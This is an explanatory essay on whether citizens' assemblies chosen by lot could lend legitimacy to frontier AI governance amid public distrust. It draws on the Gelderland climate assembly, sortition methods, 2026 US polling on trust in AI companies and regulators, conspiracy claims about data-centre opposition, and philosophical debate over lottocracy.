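# Can citizens' assemblies make AI governance legitimate when elites are distrusted?

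## What is a citizens' assembly, and what would it mean for one to confer legitimacy?

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually between 50 and 200, chosen by lot to study a public question over several days or weekends and write recommendations on it. Political scientists class it as a deliberative mini-public, a term for bodies that combine selection by lot (sortition) with time, evidence and discussion. Filling public offices by lot goes back to Athens in the fifth century BC. The modern revival began in the 1980s and sped up after 2010. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had counted 733 such processes by October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that designs assemblies and argues for more of them.

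Assemblies have dealt with abortion, same-sex marriage, city planning and, very often, climate change. In 2026 several authors proposed them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies build. Assemblies appeal partly because many people distrust both those companies and the governments that oversee them. How far an assembly could help depends on what happens inside it and on what people mean by a legitimate decision.

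### Commissioner and remit

Every assembly has a commissioner, the body that calls it, sets its question and receives its report. The question and its limits are the remit. The Dutch province of Gelderland, home to about two million people, held an assembly on climate policy in 2022. The provincial executive set it up by decree that July. Under the decree, *Instellingsbesluit Burgerforum herijking Gelders Klimaatplan* (Province of Gelderland, 2022), the members were to advise on the next revision of the province's climate plan, which aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 55% by 2030. Kristof Jacobs's study of the members' attitudes, *Have a little faith in deliberation?* (2024), names the provincial parliament as commissioner, with the executive in support. On paper, however, the executive appointed the members and received their advice.

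The question had three parts: which dilemmas residents saw in the province's climate policy, how to address them, and how to make choices that most people could accept. The assembly started from the premise that climate change is happening and that people cause it. Members could doubt whether a given measure would work or question scientists' motives, but Jacobs notes that the process had no room for doubt about human-made warming. The commissioner of an assembly thus decides much of what members can debate before they meet. An assembly on how companies should test their AI models would be similarly limited if members could not ask whether the companies should build them.

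To limit this power, DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises the commissioner to hire an independent organisation, called an operator, to run the lottery and the meetings. Separate groups choose the evidence and oversee the process. The commissioner should also publicly promise at the start to respond to the recommendations. Assemblies cost from about $47,500 for a small local one in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

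### The two-stage lottery

Organisers select the members of a citizens' assembly in two draws because they cannot compel attendance. They invite a large random sample, then draw the members from those who volunteer. The second draw is stratified, meaning that it uses quotas to match the final group to the population on traits such as age, sex, education and place of residence. If organisers could compel attendance, one draw would be enough. With k seats and n people, everyone would have the same k/n chance of selection, and a large enough panel would be close to the population in every respect, including those nobody had thought of.

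In Gelderland, 30,000 residents received an invitation and 3,300 (11%) said they were willing to take part. From these the organisers drew 160 people, with quotas for age, gender and education in particular, so a volunteer had on average about a one in twenty chance of a seat. Of those selected, 152 attended the first day and 141 the second.

The first draw is random, but the people who accept its invitations are self-selected. Gelderland's 11% is high; *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that usually only 2 to 5% of those contacted will take part. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly of 2020, wrote to 30,000 households, reaching about 60,000 eligible people, of whom 1,715 volunteered for 110 seats. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues estimate that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people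 volunteered at higher rates than others. Only four volunteers were "not at all concerned" about climate change, so the second draw could not fill the six or seven seats that such people should have held in proportion to their share of the population.

The Gelderland invitation may also have filtered out some residents. According to the decree, the organisers recruited members from an online panel, a survey that ran from June to August 2022. TU Delft's *Province of Gelderland uses Participative Value Evaluation for advice on climate policy* (2022) reports that participants looked at measures from the climate plan, advised the province which to choose, and gave their reasons. The province later put the panel at about 3,400 people, close to the 3,300 volunteers, so the two groups probably overlapped heavily. If they did, residents who did not complete a questionnaire about climate measures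 had little chance of a seat.

If a group is underrepresented among the volunteers but not absent, the second draw can correct for it. Flanigan and colleagues suppose that each person has a probability q of volunteering when invited. They then give each volunteer a chance of selection proportional to 1/q (k times 1/q, divided by the sum of 1/q over all the volunteers). Someone with a 1% chance of volunteering gets four times the weight of someone with a 4% chance, so both have the same overall chance of being selected. Nobody can observe q, so they estimated it by comparing the traits of the volunteers with those in a general population survey. Ordinary quotas correct the imbalance less well. When Flanigan and colleagues simulated the method that Climate Assembly UK's organisers used at the time, some people had less than half the fair chance k/n and others had 1.3 times the fair chance.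 The method gave too low a chance both to people with several traits associated with not volunteering, whose chances it raised too little, and to people with several traits associated with volunteering, whose chances it cut too much.

Because the pool of volunteers is skewed, organisers who make any such correction have to give some volunteers a better chance of selection than others so that the assembly resembles the public (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024, *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*).

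Quotas also ensure balance only on the traits they cover. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool and drew panels from it with different sets of quotas. Quotas on demographic traits, even with party allegiance added, reproduced the pool's spread of concern about climate change no better than a random draw. A quota on climate concern did much better. So if volunteers lean one way on a trait that organisers left out, the panel will probably lean that way too. That trait may matter a great deal to people outside the assembly. When the same respondents chose between pairs of invented candidates, shared politics and shared views on the topic did more to make them feel represented than shared age, sex or education. Organisers of an assembly on AI would therefore have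 reason to ask volunteers how worried they are about AI and set quotas based on their answers.

Two practical difficulties remain. First, even the initial draw is difficult where municipalities keep the population registers, as in Germany and Italy. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies a problem from the German assembly on nutrition, whose organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to residents of no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of an invitation. Second, members continue to select themselves after the draw by dropping out. The Gelderland decree ruled out replacements. Other organisers hold reserves, and *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) works out whom to choose as reserves.

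### Evidence, small groups and the vote

The Gelderland assembly met for four full days, one a month from September to December 2022. On the first day, members got to know one another and received background information. On the second, they heard experts, received the results of the online consultation and talked in groups of six, each with a professional facilitator responsible for making sure everyone could speak and be heard. The organisers changed the groups once during the day. On the third day, members chose sub-topics, heard more experts and began to write. On the fourth, they finished their drafts and voted as a full group on 44 recommendations. Four days is the minimum that DemocracyNext recommends, and many national assemblies take between 15 and 25 days.

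Since members start out knowing little, whoever picks the witnesses has influence. The usual safeguard is a content group of experts with differing views, which prepares a briefing pack of 50 to 200 pages and a balanced list of speakers. Members can then ask for other speakers. In Gelderland, both supporters and critics of climate measures could submit their views, and the members decided which groups to invite and how to use the submissions. The meetings were closed to the public, which shields members from lobbying but leaves outsiders reliant on written reports.

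In small groups, the members deliberate, which DemocracyNext's *Glossary* defines as weighing evidence and a range of perspectives in search of common ground. In a debate, by contrast, each side tries to win, and in bargaining people trade concessions. The drafts go through several revisions, and the members decide the final wording. Under the rule in DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, a recommendation needs the support of 75 to 80% of members to enter the final report. This threshold excludes proposals that divide the members, so the report may make them seem more united than they were.

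The members then give the report to the commissioner, who should answer it. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends that the answer state which recommendations the authority will carry out, which it will not, and why, with a public progress report after three months and every six months from then on. A recommendation is "honoured" if the deciding authority adopts it. In Gelderland, the members' advice was due by 1 March 2023, but the revised plan, the Province of Gelderland's *Gelders programma klimaat 2021-2030* (2024), did not appear until April 2024. In it the province states that the advice weighed heavily, and refers readers to a separate note on the recommendations it took over. Provincial elections had been held in the meantime, and a new executive had inherited the report. A document of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, concludes from this and similar cases that after a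 change of government, recommendations may be followed up late or never, because the new office-holders feel less bound by them.

### Deliberative polls, juries, surveys and referendums

A deliberative poll recruits and briefs people much as an assembly does, but it measures their opinions instead of asking them to write recommendations. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. A control group answers it both times without deliberating. Suppose support for a rule rises by ten points among the participants and by four in the control group. The four points could come from the news or from answering the same questions twice, so the organisers would credit deliberation with the other six. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*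 used this design to consult Americans on proposals from a Colorado law about AI systems that make decisions on matters like jobs, housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

Assemblies seldom have a control group, which makes changes among their members harder to interpret. Jacobs surveyed the Gelderland members at the start and end of the second day to see whether their populist attitudes (the view that a corrupt elite stands against a good people) had shifted. Little outside the assembly could have influenced them in between, but the surveys cover only one day, and Jacobs recommends that future studies add a control group and follow the whole event.

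A citizens' jury or consensus conference is a smaller assembly of about 12 to 30 people who question experts and write a joint report. Names and scale vary by country. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) gives a range from assemblies of about 100 people over 20 days to councils of 15 that meet for a day or two. An ordinary opinion poll records the views people already hold, without briefing or discussion. A referendum lets every eligible voter take part in the decision and choose how much to learn beforehand.

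### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide. People try to settle whether it does by arguing about equality, consent, competence, and who can remove the decision-maker. It has perceived legitimacy if people believe it reached its decision fairly and they accept the result. Researchers measure this with surveys.

The public can accept a body's decisions even if it has no right to make them, and the reverse is also possible. A company might pay for an assembly on its own AI models, pick friendly witnesses and earn excellent ratings from a public that knew nothing about the witnesses. A parliament might have every right to pass a law that people reject because they are convinced the vote was rigged. So a survey cannot establish that an assembly ought to have a say over AI, and a philosophical argument for giving it one cannot establish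 that people will accept the outcome. The distinction matters more when people distrust elites, because that distrust is sometimes well founded, and in those cases a procedure that only makes people more accepting does not obviously benefit them.

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) measures perceived legitimacy by how fair people think the process was and how willing they are to accept the decision. It applies both measures only to people who had wanted a different decision, because approval from people who got their way reveals little about the procedure. A villager who wanted a wind farm and gets one will probably call the process fair however the province made the decision. If her neighbour, who opposed the wind farm, accepts it more readily after one procedure than after another, the difference must come from the procedure.

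Legitimacy also matters in practice, because every decision on a disputed question leaves many people living under a rule they dislike. The state can punish them into obeying, but this is expensive and can be hard to defend. According to procedural fairness theory in psychology, people also tend to feel obliged to accept an outcome they opposed if they judge the procedure fair.

Germann and colleagues built their experiment around this idea. They asked 1,309 people in Ireland for their view on a policy, then described a fictional decision that always went against that view. In some versions, a mini-public had advised beforehand, and the final decision either followed its advice or overturned it. When the decision followed the advice, the mini-public had also opposed what the respondent wanted, whereas an overturned recommendation meant that a group of ordinary citizens had taken the respondent's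 side and the authorities, or voters in a referendum, had overruled them. Respondents could feel very differently about these two kinds of loss, and a study that ignored whether the recommendations were followed would miss the difference.

### Effects on participants, on the wider public and on policy

Claims that assemblies "work" often conflate different kinds of effect. One is the effect on participants: what they learn, whether they change their minds, and whether they come to trust officials or one another more. Most research on mini-publics has studied this effect because participants are easy to find and survey. But the Gelderland assembly began with 152 participants in a province of two million. However much they changed, public opinion in the province could not shift unless something reached the people who did not take part.

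Those people form the wider public. They hear none of the evidence and meet none of the members. At most they learn that a group of citizens drawn by lot recommended something, and perhaps whether the government listened. Researchers therefore study the effect on the wider public with survey experiments such as the Irish one, in which they randomly vary what respondents read about how a decision was made. If an assembly is to make a rule about frontier AI acceptable to people who distrust those who wrote it, it must do so among the wider public, since almost everyone the rule affects will have had no part in the assembly.

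An assembly's effect on policy is the difference between what the authority decided and what it would have decided without the assembly. It is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe that alternative decision. Counting adopted recommendations can overstate the effect, since politicians may adopt the proposals they already favoured and drop the rest. It can also understate the effect if the assembly's report changes the terms of public debate and a later government acts on it under another name.

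## Who distrusts the people deciding about frontier AI, and when is that distrust conspiratorial?

Proposals for assemblies on frontier AI assume that the public does not trust the people who now make the decisions. Polls from 2026 support this assumption for the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. The level of distrust they report depends on whom the question names and where the pollster draws the line between trust and distrust.

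### Trust in companies, regulators and experts

The largest of these polls comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how much confidence 5,119 US adults, surveyed between 17 and 23 February, had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. For the government, 41% answered "not too much" and 26% "none", a total of 67%, up from 62% in August 2024. For the companies, the same two answers total 59%, unchanged from 2024. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% in the companies.

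The remaining respondents answered "some", a fifth of the sample when asked about the government and a quarter when asked about the companies. Pollsters classify this answer differently. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) counts "some" as trust, yet only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Counted the same way, the companies in Pew's survey would score 33%. Gallup's question is also broader, because it covers businesses in general, including a bank with a chatbot as well as the firms that build the models.

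CBS News (2026) and the pollster YouGov asked 2,064 adults in mid-May whether US government policy would make sure people use AI in appropriate ways. Two-thirds thought it certainly or probably would not.

The distrust extends well beyond AI. In the first half of June, Gallup (2026) found that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, 27% in the presidency and 9% in Congress. Confidence in experts also matters, because assembly members rely on expert witnesses. In the same poll, 38% had that much confidence in higher education and 28% in the medical system, though neither figure directly measures trust in scientists, let alone AI researchers.

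In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country compared. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Many of the best-known assemblies took place in Europe, so a result from Ireland or the Netherlands may not apply in a country where trust is this low. Distrust of AI companies is less confined to the United States. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

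### Party, age, income and use

The American totals have held steady, but the parties have swapped places. In August 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). (Both groups include people who lean towards the party.) The parties did not differ in their confidence in the companies in 2024, but now 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats lack confidence in them. Some of the distrust of government in these polls is therefore distrust of whoever is governing, and an assembly called by a sitting administration would probably inherit it.

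Trust has fallen fastest among young adults. Gallup found that the share of Americans under 30 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. The United States also has a 29-point gap in trust between high and low earners, the widest found in *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) by Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in many countries each year.

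Distrust of AI companies extends to people who use their products. Between 16 June and 19 July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) survey asked 1,320 US adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 71% said "too little", compared with 63% of heavy users. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a similar result when they asked 2,122 adults about a legal right to deal with a human being in places such as hospitals and courts. More than 73% wanted one, and one of the researchers, quoted in Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, was surprised that daily users of AI wanted regulation too.

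People's opinion of AI can differ from their trust in those in charge of it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that in early October, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. A majority disapproved of how President Donald Trump was handling it, and many trusted neither party on the issue.

Few of these people want to be left without a regulator. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults conducted on 18 and 19 June. When the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say, 16% would give it to the company, and 35% were not sure. Four in five would let the federal government block the release of a risky system. Together with Pew's 67%, these results suggest that people want their government to regulate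 AI but doubt that it will. The poll didn't offer a third body as an option for the final say, so we can't tell how many respondents would have preferred one.

People who distrust those deciding about frontier AI may not trust a panel of fellow citizens either. Edelman (2026) reports that seven in ten people worldwide, and the same share in the United States, are unwilling or hesitant to trust someone with different values, background or sources of information. An assembly chosen to resemble the whole country consists largely of people who differ from any one citizen in these ways.

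### Complaints that need no secret

Two people may both tell a pollster that they have no confidence in AI companies, but for different reasons. One may think that a firm judging the safety of its own product has a reason to pass it, while the other may think that executives and officials have secretly agreed to impoverish everyone else.

Benjamin Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, defines a conspiracy theory in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (2026) as one that attributes events to a secret plot by powerful people with malevolent ends. Such a theory can be true, because organisations do conceal damaging information and coordinate in secret. Belief in it becomes faulty when a person accepts no other explanation and treats contrary evidence as further proof of the plot. The term "conspiracy belief" is best kept for this faulty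 kind, in which someone believes in a secret, harmful plan without adequate evidence or against the evidence. Elite distrust is the broader belief that those in power are incompetent, self-interested or unresponsive, and it may be well founded.

Several common complaints about AI's decision-makers don't depend on anything secret. One is that companies have a conflict of interest, because they earn money by releasing models and also propose the rules for releasing them. In a Verasight survey, 43% of respondents thought the companies had designed these proposals mainly for their own benefit, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% for both reasons equally. A third did not know enough to say. This is a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it. Anyone can investigate it by reading a proposal and working out whose costs it raises. A company may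 be sincerely worried about AI and still stand to gain from the rules it proposes.

The complaint about influence is similar. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports July polling of battleground congressional districts in which voters disliked AI companies and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* accuses the companies of spending massively on lobbying and setting up "phony" coalitions. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that campaigns against the companies, so its accusation is not enough evidence by itself. The accusation involves concealment, but it is specific enough to check, since somebody paid for each coalition and there should be records of the payments.

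Jobs are a harder case. Large majorities in the CBS News poll thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain power for themselves and to replace human workers. This sounds close to Dow's example of a conspiracy theory, that companies are building AI to destroy jobs so that citizens will come to depend on a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. But respondents could suspect companies of wanting to replace workers without believing a conspiracy theory, because the companies have talked about mass unemployment themselves, as Harmeet Kaur of CNN notes in *To Silicon Valley, anything could be a 'psyop'*. The conspiracy theory adds a hidden purpose behind the job losses and leaves out ordinary motives such as profit. Smaller majorities of the CBS respondents also credited the companies with ordinary motives, such as advancing science and medicine and making everyday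 tasks simpler. Because these were all majority views, some people must have held both the good and the bad ones, which would be odd for someone who believed in a malevolent plot.

People could also object even if every executive were honest, because a handful of firms decide what to build and when to release it, and the people who will live with the results did not choose them. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. Voters seem to be growing more worried about private power in general. In a poll described in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% thought big technology companies were the greater threat to the country and 47% thought the government was, compared with 35% and 58% in 2019.

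### Claims of a hidden plan

The best-documented conspiracy claim about AI in 2026 circulates among powerful people and is about the public. Americans have turned against data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Annenberg's researchers found that the share of adults who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. The rise was just as large among the 1,241 people who answered both times, so a change in the sample does not explain it. Opposition grew among Democrats (57% to 69%) and more among Republicans (39% to 54%).

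Some people in the technology industry attributed this to China. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) describes how the idea that China pays local activists spread through Silicon Valley "despite a lack of evidence". Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the argument over data centres "a documented psyop" (psychological operation). Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate.

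The claim is partly plausible. Il Foglio's *What if China were entirely to blame for the data centres?* (2026) grants that the idea of foreign powers trying to sway American opinion has some basis, and ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) discusses a study of such activity by the firm Alethea. That study covered only opposition to data centres and had no evidence that foreign campaigns had stirred up wider criticism of AI. The most likely reading, given in *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, is that any interference adds to existing tensions. Kaur lists these as electricity bills, environmental damage, doubts about the promised jobs, and noise.

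Supporters of the theory also point to how much the opposition has achieved. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) describes a letter citing an estimate that campaigns have delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. But that figure measures only the damage to developers, which residents who dislike noise could have caused without outside help.

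It is conspiratorial to conclude that opposition is not real because a foreign state is posting about the issue. The conclusion is also convenient for officials, since one who believes that protesters are repeating Chinese propaganda has no reason to answer them about the noise. A lottery may have a modest advantage over a public hearing here. Critics would struggle to argue that Beijing paid assembly members to turn up when nobody, including the organisers, knew who they would be, though they could still say that propaganda had reached the members beforehand.

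In September, Trump supplied the political version by calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax (Stan, 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). Polling that week put Republican opposition to data centres at 47%, far too high for the backlash to be a Democratic invention. The Skeptic also quotes Trump as calling warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, with no evidence of such a plot. At the end of the month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Widespread worry does not make the danger real, but a campaign to invent that worry would have had to deceive most of the country.

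Some people also claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to frighten legislators into writing rules that only large firms can afford to follow. In its modest form, this is another suspicion of regulatory capture and is reasonable to investigate. It becomes a conspiracy belief when people treat every warning as part of the scheme, even warnings from those with no financial interest, and take a researcher's sincerity as evidence that the scheme is working.

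It is unclear how many people hold beliefs of this kind. The published questions from Pew, CBS News, Annenberg and Verasight cover confidence, motives and regulation, but none describes a secret plan and asks whether respondents believe in it. Verasight's 43% comes closest, but it combines people who expect companies to lobby for their own interests with any who think the warnings are fake. To separate the two groups, a pollster would have to state the plot explicitly and ask what evidence, if any, would change respondents' minds.

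### What an assembly should do with each

Suppose an AI company pays for a citizens' assembly, and afterward the share of Americans without confidence in such companies falls from 59% to 45%, while the company tests and releases its models exactly as before. The conflict of interest that justified the distrust would remain, but millions of people would have stopped paying attention to it and would be less able to protect themselves. Judged by surveys of confidence alone, the assembly would still look like a success.

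Now suppose the members recommend that companies publish their safety tests and submit their most powerful systems to independent review before release, which 89% of Verasight's respondents already support. If the company complies and distrust falls, people have responded to a change in its conduct. We can tell the two cases apart by looking at what happens when a company ignores its assembly. Trust should then stay low or drop further, and if it rises anyway, the assembly has worked as advertising. This is one reason the Irish experiment by Germann and colleagues, which varied whether the authorities followed the mini-public's advice, is a better model than a before-and-after poll. It is also why it matters who paid for the deliberations that AI companies have already run.

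A fall in conspiracy beliefs is welcome even if the companies do nothing, provided that people gave them up because of evidence. Experiments can test whether deliberation has that effect. The more immediate danger is that whoever writes the remit will treat a well-founded complaint as a conspiracy theory. A commissioner could close few questions about frontier AI as fairly as Gelderland's commissioner closed the question of human-made warming. As Dow points out, even the people building the most advanced systems disagree sharply about what comes next. An assembly on data centres could treat the China theory as an ordinary question of fact, call Alethea's analysts and the residents who object as witnesses, and ask both sides for their evidence.

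## Why might a body chosen by lot have the right to be heard, and why might it not?

Even if an assembly on data centres questioned both sides fairly, people outside it would need a reason to care what it concluded, and a government would need a reason to treat its report differently from a petition or a lobbyist's brief. Political theorists have offered several reasons, and critics have disputed all of them. Most of the criticism concerns assemblies that make binding decisions, so it is much weaker against assemblies that only advise.

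### The case for choosing by lot

One argument for a body chosen by lot is equality. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, whereas election candidates have to stand out, which takes money, time or fame. Landa and Pevnick (2020) set out this case in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* before criticising it. They cite figures showing that nearly half the members of the US Congress had a net worth of over a million dollars and more than half were lawyers or bankers. No experiment can settle whether political equality requires an equal chance of a seat. In practice, assemblies provide one only roughly, because so many people decline the invitation.

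James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, bases his case for such bodies on their members' resemblance to the public. The members begin with roughly the same opinions as everyone else, then get information and time to think. Their final opinions should therefore show what the whole population would think given the same opportunity. Organisers can check the starting opinions against an ordinary survey. To test whether the final opinions also represent the public, they could draw two assemblies separately, give them the same question, and compare the results. If the two disagreed widely, neither could claim to show what the public would think.

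Members also owe nothing to campaign donors and don't have to seek reelection. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero cites this as a reason to replace elected legislatures with single-issue legislatures chosen by lot. Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's book, praises him for facing both the promise and the dangers of democracy. Guerrero's claim implies that an assembly's choice would be further from what wealthy interests wanted than a legislature's choice on the same question.

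The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a body chosen by lot benefits from its diversity. People who think in different ways notice different things, so a mixed group can solve a problem better than a group of similar people who are individually more able. Researchers could test this on questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a project will exceed its budget, but testing it is much harder on questions of value, where no later event shows who was right.

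John Dryzek, another theorist of deliberation, sets a more demanding standard. He holds that decisions are legitimate so far as they win "reflective assent through participation in authentic deliberation by all those subject" to them (quoted in Lafont 2017, *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*). An assembly of 150 people cannot meet that standard alone. It could contribute if people outside it came to agree with its conclusions after hearing the members' reasons. An experiment could distinguish this from the effect of merely hearing that "citizens decided".

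### Following people one did not choose

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, shares Dryzek's ideal and thinks assemblies with binding power violate it. In her view, citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose, and a law is legitimate only if the people bound by it can accept it as their own. A binding assembly would persuade its members and leave everyone else to obey, which she calls blind deference.

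Supporters usually say that an assembly both mirrors the public and filters out ill-informed opinion. Lafont argues that they cannot rely on both claims. If the assembly deserves power because its filtered opinions are better, it is odd to insist that it resemble the public. Courts, for example, exclude biased people from juries, and a panel of experts might do even better on technical subjects. It also becomes hard to explain why the unfiltered public should keep voting in elections.

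One argument for giving an assembly power is that its members are like the rest of us. Lafont grants that they are less likely than politicians to have hidden agendas. But a representative sample of a divided country is also divided, so its majority cannot share everyone's values. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the opposite advice from the Chamber of Commerce, and she does not know which side the assembly took until she reads its report. If she accepts the report because she agrees with it, she is trusting her own judgment, not the assembly's. Deliberation is also meant to change members' opinions, and once it has, they no longer mirror the public. Lafont warns that they could become "the ultimate usurpers" if they spoke in the public's name.

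Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for replacing the state pension system with privately invested individual accounts fell from 69% to 29%. He attributes the drop to participants realising how much risk they would bear. A government has to follow some majority, and he would have it follow the majority that has thought about the question, just as a court takes a jury's vote after the trial.

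The Japanese figures partly support him. At least 58% of the people who began in favour must have changed their minds, so another supporter who knew only the result had good reason to suspect that she would have done the same. That is a reason for her to look at the arguments again, but it does not oblige her to obey, since she might have been among those who heard everything and still wanted private accounts. The reason is much weaker when opinion moves less. If support had fallen from 55% to 45%, as few as 18% of the original supporters could have changed their minds.

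Lafont also has a practical objection. The philosopher Philip Pettit worried that politicians would exploit a horrific crime to demand harsher sentences, and proposed that a commission including representative citizens oversee sentencing instead. Lafont answers that the public would remain just as easy to inflame. European politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most citizens have settled views on it, and she thinks only informing the whole public can produce such views. An AI rule that an assembly imposed on an unconvinced public would also be vulnerable to any politician who campaigned against it. Her remedy assumes that a country has time to inform and debate with the whole public.

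Lafont and Urbinati (2025), in *The Lottocratic Mentality*, extend the criticism to government by lot in general, which they call "technopopulism". They see populism in the idea that an assembly embodies the people, and technocracy in the idea that political problems have correct solutions. They also reject the argument from equality, because government by lot equalises people's chances of ruling over others, whereas voters in an election all exercise power together by choosing between parties and programmes. In Gelderland, a resident had about a 1 in 12,500 chance of a seat in the climate assembly. If its advice had been binding, 160 people would have ruled two million.

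Pénigaud de Mourgues argues in *The Oasis and the Mirage* that "technopopulism" is an unfair name for people who explicitly reject both populism and rule by experts. Drawing on his observation of two French assemblies, he complains that both sides argue about the concept and neglect the practice. He notes that elected parliaments also try to reflect and refine the public's views. He adds that an assembly has no natural right to govern, so it would have to win the public's consent by giving reasons. But the public would also need a way to withdraw that consent, which a lottery does not provide.

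### Members nobody can vote out

Landa and Pevnick, who teach politics at New York University, argue that an elected official who betrays the voters risks losing the next election, while a member chosen by lot will leave office however she behaves. If she wants to profit from her position, her best strategy may be to please someone who can reward her afterwards. A trade association could influence her without offering a bribe if it had a reputation for giving former assembly members good jobs. If an assembly could block the release of an AI model, the company that built it would have a strong reason to reward members in this way.

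They consider several remedies and find a drawback in each. Relying on civic duty means expecting people to turn down large rewards. Punishing bad decisions, as many historical systems of lot did, would scare off cautious people and leave a panel of risk-takers. Resemblance to the public offers limited protection, because holding office gives members opportunities the public lacks, such as raising their own pay. Short terms leave members dependent on civil servants, who know more and can wait for them to go, while longer terms give lobbyists more time to influence them. The diversity Landemore emphasizes doesn't help much if members are looking for private gain, since it improves decisions only when they are trying to find a good one.

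Guerrero argues that a lobby can more easily make voters like a candidate than teach ordinary people which detailed law to write. Landa and Pevnick reply that lobbies would promote broad ideologies instead, and that energy companies would still try to shape public opinion on climate change. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, another review of Guerrero's book, similarly objects that members may arrive with views that powerful interests have already shaped through the media.

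This argument is theoretical, and Landa and Pevnick acknowledge that no country governed by lot exists to test it. They also compare well-designed assemblies with well-designed elections, which may not reassure citizens whose elections work badly. But their argument does weaken the common defence that lobbies have mostly left assemblies alone, because little has depended on those assemblies. British Columbia's assembly had the power to put a proposal to voters, but it dealt with the choice of voting system, which had no obvious winners and losers in advance. Rules for frontier AI do have obvious winners and losers, so the experience of earlier assemblies is weak evidence of how lobbies would treat one with power over AI companies.

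### The case against "democratizing AI"

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from a system's design to its deployment. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted calls for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that already take collective decisions more democratic.

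*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that when companies write the rules for what a model may say, the public experiences this as a kind of government and asks who authorised it. The argument concerns perceived legitimacy, so it shows that people will ask this question, not that the companies owe them a vote. It also counts against company procedures. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it cannot explain why Meta should have such power over speech. An assembly run by an AI company would have the same limitation.

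Cost is less of a problem for assemblies than for the broad participation Himmelreich criticizes, because an assembly occupies a hundred or so people for a few weekends. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* shares his worry about expense and the burden on citizens, and prefers indirect democratic oversight. In reply, *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes matching the spending to the risk and comparing it with the cost of harmful systems. By that test, a national assembly could be worth holding for a rule on frontier models, but hardly for every chatbot update.

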